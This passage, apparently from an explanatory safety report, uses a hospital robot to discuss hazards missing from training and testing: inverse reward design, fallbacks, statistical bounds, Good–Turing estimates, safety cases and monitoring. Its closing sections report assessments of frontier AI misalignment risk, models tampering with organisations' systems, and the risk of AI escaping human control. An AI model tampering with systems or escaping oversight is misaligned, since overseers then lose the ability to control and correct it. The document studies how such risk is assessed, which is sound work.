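In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) studied image classes that have no calibration examples. Some existing methods treat such a class as possible for every image, which would be equivalent to a safety filter refusing every action. Others use the threshold shared by all classes. Octadion and colleagues instead predicted a threshold for each class from the classifier's weights. Among the classes without calibration examples, the lowest share of images whose predicted set included the right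 label rose by about 6 percentage points. But the classifier had weights for these classes because it had trained on them, whereas a filter trained on dry corridors has none for wet floors.

Developers can calibrate a hazard detector on normal runs, so they don't need recorded hazards. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does this to detect failures in robot tasks, raising an alarm when a run deviates from the average more than most normal runs did. This approximately limits the rate of false alarms, but not the rate of missed hazards.

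### Wariness about things training never tested

Developers who suspect a gap but don't know what is missing can try to make the agent cautious about anything its training left open. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to do this for an agent with a hand-written reward. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to meet only dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward that favours short routes and dirt. The robot later comes across lava, which the reward doesn't mention.

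Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and only for the environment the designer had in mind. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. If w̃ are the weights that the designer wrote and w are the weights that would express what the designer really wants, then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the robot's initial belief about w, and φ̃ is the average of the features the robot encounters when it follows the written reward in training. β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up how well the other rewards the designer could have written would have done in the same environment.

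Training contains no lava, so the lava feature is always zero there. The weight on lava has no effect on w·φ̃ or on Z(w), so the robot remains as uncertain about that weight as it was at the start. The robot draws a sample of plausible weights and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them.

Suppose the hospital robot loses 1 point per metre and can take either a wet corridor of 20 m or a dry one of 30 m. The written reward does not include wetness, so the wet corridor scores −20 and the dry one −30. If the plausible weights for wetness include −5 per metre, the wet corridor's worst score is −120, so the robot takes the dry one. It then travels an extra 10 m even if the wet floor is harmless.

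Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps in which 5% of the squares were lava. Robots that used it entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method worked almost as well when the robot received 50 raw measurements of each square instead of a lava feature. But both kinds of robot did considerably worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as a target.

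An encoder that drops a hazard variable has much the same effect as that classifier. If the hospital robot's features are identical for wet and dry floors, the weight on wetness has no feature to multiply, and the wet corridor scores −20 even in the worst case. The method can make an agent wary of a variable it has no reason to use, but only if the agent's representation encodes that variable.

Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid new things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect robots will need to ask the designer about unfamiliar features. In a hospital, a robot that avoided everything new might take a detour to avoid a repainted wall.

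Caution can instead depend on how reliable the agent's recent predictions have been. The filter in *When World Models Lie* is most cautious at the start of a run, when it has few prediction errors to learn from. That could help if the robot starts on a wet floor, but less so if it drives along a dry corridor for several minutes before reaching a spill.

### When the fallback is unsafe

When a filter refuses an action, the robot needs a fallback action. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* that the choice of fallback can matter more than the exact rule for refusing. In their simulation, a robot arm carried objects past a charged battery, and a metal object close to both terminals could cause a short circuit. They tested several fallbacks with the same filter, which refused any action that would bring the object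 within 10 mm of a terminal. A run counted as hazardous if the object came within 20 mm of both terminals.

| Fallback | Task completed | Hazardous runs | Actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45% | 27% | 0% |
| Hold still | 15% | 5% | 21% |
| Move away from the terminals | 44% | 2% | 2% |
| Make a small correction | 45% | 16% | 2% |
| Search for an acceptable action close to the original | 52% | 36% | 4% |

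Holding still left the object near the terminals, so the filter kept blocking actions and the arm rarely finished its task. The small corrections and the search also kept the object close to the danger, and the search led to more hazardous runs than using no filter. Moving away was safe and practical, but the filter in these tests had exact measurements. When its estimate of the object's size was off by around 10 mm, the share of hazardous runs when moving away was the fallback rose from 2% to 12%.

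Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails* that the usual fallbacks of self-driving cars assume that a car is safer when it moves less and that surrounding traffic can adapt. Their examples include a car that stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and blocked an ambulance, and about ten robotaxis that stopped together in the narrow streets of a San Francisco neighbourhood. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian did so while pulling over.

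*Physical AI* (2026) notes that an immediate stop can also be wrong for an arm with a heavy load or a robot that has to keep its balance. The robot may first have to put the load down or reach a stable position. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives robots fallbacks to try in order: stop, reverse to the last position that offered an acceptable action, make a new plan, and ask a person to take over. It also recommends reporting both the collision rate and how often the robot uses these fallbacks, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is of little use.

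Developers can also limit a vehicle to conditions that its fallback can handle, as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) proposes for cars with remote drivers. If such a car loses its connection and simply brakes, a human driver behind it is likely to run into it. The hospital robot needs a similar limit because its fallback is braking, which is much less effective on a wet floor. Even a filter that recognised the water would have to prevent the robot from driving on while the person was still at least 1.88 m away.

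## How much can be claimed before deployment?

Suppose the hospital robot's developers have repaired every gap they found, and the robot then makes 3,000 test approaches to a dummy without touching it. This record puts an upper limit on the robot's failure rate under the test conditions, but the limit is higher than many people expect, and it does not apply to conditions that the tests left out.

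### No failures in 3,000 trials

Let p be the chance that the robot hits the dummy on one approach. If the approaches are independent, the chance of n clean approaches in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developers want the largest p that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time, so they solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

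p ≈ 3/n

If a robot makes n test approaches without hitting anyone, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 approaches, the bound is 0.1%. A robot that hit someone on 0.1% of approaches would pass this test about one time in twenty. If it made 200 approaches a day in a hospital, it would hit a person every five days on average.

The upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly as testing continues. Showing that fatal crashes happen less than once per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) consider a hypothetical developer with 10 million miles of road tests. By the rule of three, even if none of those miles included a fatal crash, the true rate could still be as high as one per 3.3 million miles. They add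 that developers probably couldn't afford to repeat full-scale testing before every software update.

The rule is very useful for missing hazards because it doesn't require a list of them. If 2% of the 3,000 approaches had been on wet floors, a robot that always failed there would have hit the dummy about 60 times, whether or not anyone had thought of wet floors as a hazard.

### The chance of a new type of event

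Once the developers have a log of hazard events, such as collisions and near misses, they can also estimate how likely the next event is to be of a type they have never seen. Good and Turing developed the method while trying to break the Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) poses the problem with an urn of coloured balls. After some draws, what is the chance that the next ball has a new colour? The Good–Turing estimate, as *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives it, is

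chance of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of events)

If a log of 400 events includes 12 that are the only ones of their type, the estimate is 12/400, or 3%.

This works because we can treat each of the 400 events in turn as if it had come last. Its type would then be new only if no other event shared it, which is true of exactly 12 events. The algebra gives the same answer. A type with probability p appears exactly once in n events with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that the type is absent from the first n − 1 events and occurs in the next. Summing over all types gives the average chance of a new type after n − 1 events.

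The 3% is the chance that a logged event is of a new type. If one approach in 1,000 leads to a logged event, a new type will turn up about once in 33,000 approaches. The 3% covers all new types combined, so it could come from one fairly common type or hundreds of very rare ones, and it doesn't measure how serious they are.

The estimate is also rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a worst-case average squared error of about 0.61/n. For 400 events, that means a typical error of about 4 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. The error is probably smaller for a log with only 12 types seen only once, but chance alone could easily have made that count 8 or 16. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that the estimate is reliable only under assumptions about how the probabilities are distributed. If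 no type appears exactly once in the log, the estimate is zero, even though unseen hazards may remain.

### When the tests leave the hazard out

Both methods assume that the trials or events are independent, come from the same mix of situations as real use, and are recorded correctly. A hazard missing from an agent's representation tends to violate these assumptions.

If all 3,000 approaches were on dry floors, the 0.1% bound applies only to dry floors. Suppose 2% of approaches in the hospital will be on wet ones. As far as the tests show, the overall collision rate could be as high as

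0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

Ten times as many dry approaches would bring this figure down only to about 2.0%. The developers also need the cleaning schedule to get the 2%, because their tests contain no information about it.

Repetition can make a test look larger than it is. If the robot made 100 approaches in each of 30 corridors, a fault that depends on the corridor had only 30 chances to appear, so the bound for that kind of fault is closer to 10%. Robots that run the same software also tend to fail together. Koopman points out in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that computer drivers lose the independence that comes from human drivers reacting in different ways. If every traffic light fails and 98% of a fleet of 1,000 cars cope, the other 20 are in trouble at the same time.

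If the robot writes the log from its learned features, a near miss on a wet floor may look like an ordinary approach and never be recorded. Other events may be recorded under the wrong type, as when the Cruise car classified running over a pedestrian as a side collision. Suppose eight of the 400 events are labeled "late braking, heavy load", but a person who watches the videos finds eight different causes that occur nowhere else in the log. The number of one-off types then rises from 12 to 20, and the estimate from 3% to 5%. The developers therefore need a record that doesn't depend on the robot's representation, such as data from a contact sensor in the bumper, reviewed video or reports from nurses.

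### Many kinds of rare event

A hazard can be absent from representative tests just because it is rare. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a dry road made slippery by oil or sand. Each such event is unlikely, but there may be so many kinds that together they are a serious risk. Statisticians call this a heavy tail.

The invented figures below compare two cities where a self-driving car meets a dangerous surprise every 10,000 miles. In each city, the developers drive a million miles and then fix every kind of surprise they met.

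| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100,000 miles | Once per 100 million miles |
| Surprises in the first million miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Good–Turing estimate afterwards | About 0% | About 99% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Almost no surprises left | About 10,100 |

The same effort removes nearly all the danger in City A and about 1% of it in City B. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), an early statement of Koopman's argument, warns that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. The Good–Turing estimate shows the developers which city they are in, provided they sort the surprises into the right types.

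*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that ISO 21448, the carmakers' standard for hazards that arise without a fault, requires developers to evaluate this residual risk before release. The chance of encountering an unknown hazardous scenario has to be "sufficiently small". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk but doesn't provide the numbers needed. Koopman and Wagner doubt that developers in a place like City B could afford to find enough of the unknown scenarios, even if all the evidence about known hazards looked good.

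### Putting the claim in a safety case

Developers can set out what they believe, and why, in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a documented, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Developers divide the main claim into smaller claims, and each needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it.

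Safety engineers call a reason to doubt some part of the argument a defeater. Part of the hospital robot's safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never exceeds 1 m/s near people | A speed limiter separate from the learned policy | The limiter may misjudge where people are |
| Every floor lets the robot brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, so it stops within 1 m | Braking tests on dry, wet and newly polished floors | A new cleaning product may be more slippery than water |
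| The hazard analysis is complete enough | STPA, interviews with cleaners and nurses, the Good–Turing estimate | Everyone consulted may have missed the same hazard |

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for each doubt, or defeater, with entries for the claim it affects, its possible impact, how someone will monitor it, and the risk that remains. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the defeaters in a safety case for an advanced AI system. One is that a comparison with human abilities would understate the risk if the AI used strategies that no human would. The paper cautions that an open defeater doesn't mean the case will fail.

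The third row of the robot's table is the hardest to support. Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases rely on engineers having analysed all the hazards, whereas developers discover many of an AI system's capabilities and failures only after training. An outside supplier may also update the model, and the system's owner cannot control this. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend updating the case throughout the system's life. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) similarly criticise industry standards for concentrating on specific, identified hazards when driverless cars work in an open world.

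Since no list of hazards is certain to be complete, a safety case also needs to state where it stops applying. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends defining these limits by the model's version, its capabilities and where it operates, and specifying events that require a fresh assessment. For the hospital robot, those events could include a software update, a move to another building or a change of floor polish.

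### Monitoring for surprises

After release, developers can check whether the claims still hold. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires them to use safety performance indicators to do this. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as unexpected fail-safe activations, give a warning before anyone is hurt. The standard doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

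*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that an indicator can reveal a hazard nobody has named, because it measures whether the claim holds rather than looking for a particular threat to it. The hospital robot could measure its deceleration every time it brakes and alert the developers if it falls below 0.6 m/s². Suppose the new disinfectant leaves its invisible film and the deceleration drops to 0.55 m/s². At 1 m/s the robot still stops in 0.91 m, so nobody gets hurt, and the developers learn that something has changed. The measurement has to come from the wheels or a motion sensor, since the learned features may not respond to the film.

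Near misses usually happen more often than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. If the robot had 100 near misses for every collision, 3,000 approaches without a near miss would suggest a collision rate below 0.001%. But that ratio comes from familiar hazards. A new hazard can turn a normal approach straight into a collision, as the wet floor did when the robot still drove at 1.5 m/s.

Monitoring also works better with a small release. Suppose a hazard harms someone on one approach in 100,000, and the developers need a week to respond after the first case. A fleet that makes 20,000 approaches a day will cause another 1.4 cases on average in that week. A pilot fleet that makes 1,000 a day will cause 0.07, but it will take about 100 days rather than five to reach its first case.

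Developers of self-driving cars are supposed to be confident that a car is safe before they allow large-scale use, but they need large-scale use to gain that confidence. Koopman and Wagner therefore propose releasing a car when tests and sound engineering support a reasonable expectation of safety, then using data from the road to reduce the uncertainty. They warn developers not to lower their initial standards on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs.

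### What an outside assessor could confirm

Developers of frontier AI models now face the same difficulty. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argued that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally was very unlikely. It also claimed that its threat modelling was sufficient, much like the claim in the third row of the robot's safety case.

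METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

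The doubt about detection matters because a clean result is weak evidence if the test would probably have missed a fault. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious fault. If the tests would reveal the fault 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that probability to about 1%. If they would reveal it only 20% of the time, the probability falls to about 8%. Tests on dry floors would never reveal the hospital robot's fault, so a clean result from them should not change anyone's estimate.

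An earlier review by METR (2026) also judged a conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it. Anthropic had claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish the claim.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic rated the chance of its models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions as "very low" in February, but raised the rating to "low" in August because of cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

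### Statistical bounds or restricted operation?

Some developers and assessors think they can measure the remaining risk well enough to justify wide use. Kodiak, which makes self-driving software for trucks, says it breaks driving down into events, from the mundane to the rare, so that it can estimate risk "with bounded uncertainty". It also has a tool that searches for hazardous scenarios the company has not yet encountered. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a framework by Edward Schwalb that tightens the bound on the remaining risk step by step.

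DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, discusses how to concentrate tests on rare failures and still estimate how often they occur in normal use. Suppose one in 1,000 of the hospital robot's approaches involves a heavy load on a slope. The developers run 500 tests under those conditions and see 10 collisions, a rate of 2%. These conditions add 0.002 percentage points to the overall collision rate, so random testing would produce such a collision only about once in 50,000 approaches. This calculation is valid only if the developers thought to test heavy loads on slopes and know how often the two occur together.

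Others doubt that such estimates can support unrestricted use. Koopman argues that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without remote human assistants, except within very tight operating limits. The car also has to recognize when it needs help, and he warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unusual situations. A robot that represents a wet floor as dry, for example, has no basis for requesting help. Similarly, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI systems might try to escape human control, and she considers it hard to bound the risk with confidence even a few months ahead.

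The disagreement depends largely on whether future use will resemble the tests. A robot arm behind a fence, doing one job with the same parts every day, may operate in nearly the same conditions for years, so a statistical bound from testing is informative. There is much less reason to expect such stability for a car in a changing city or a software agent whose tools and tasks change every month. The acceptable failure rate matters too. Developers can demonstrate a rate of one in 1,000 in a few weeks of testing, but for one in 100 million they have to rely on some argument other than test results.

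An operating limit can supply part of that argument, because the robot's stopping distance at 1 m/s follows from the physics of braking rather than from a count of trials without failures. But the floor must allow the robot to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. Black ice at an entrance could reduce the deceleration to 0.3 m/s², and the robot would then need 1.67 m to stop.

The hospital robot's developers could use both methods. They could limit its speed to 1 m/s and repeat the 3,000 approaches in randomly chosen corridors, at the times of day when it will work, with the floors as the cleaners leave them. If the robot never touched the dummy, they could claim a collision rate below 0.1% per approach in that building, at that speed and with those cleaning products. When the hospital changes its disinfectant, the claim should lapse until someone has measured how well the robot brakes on floors cleaned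 with the new one.
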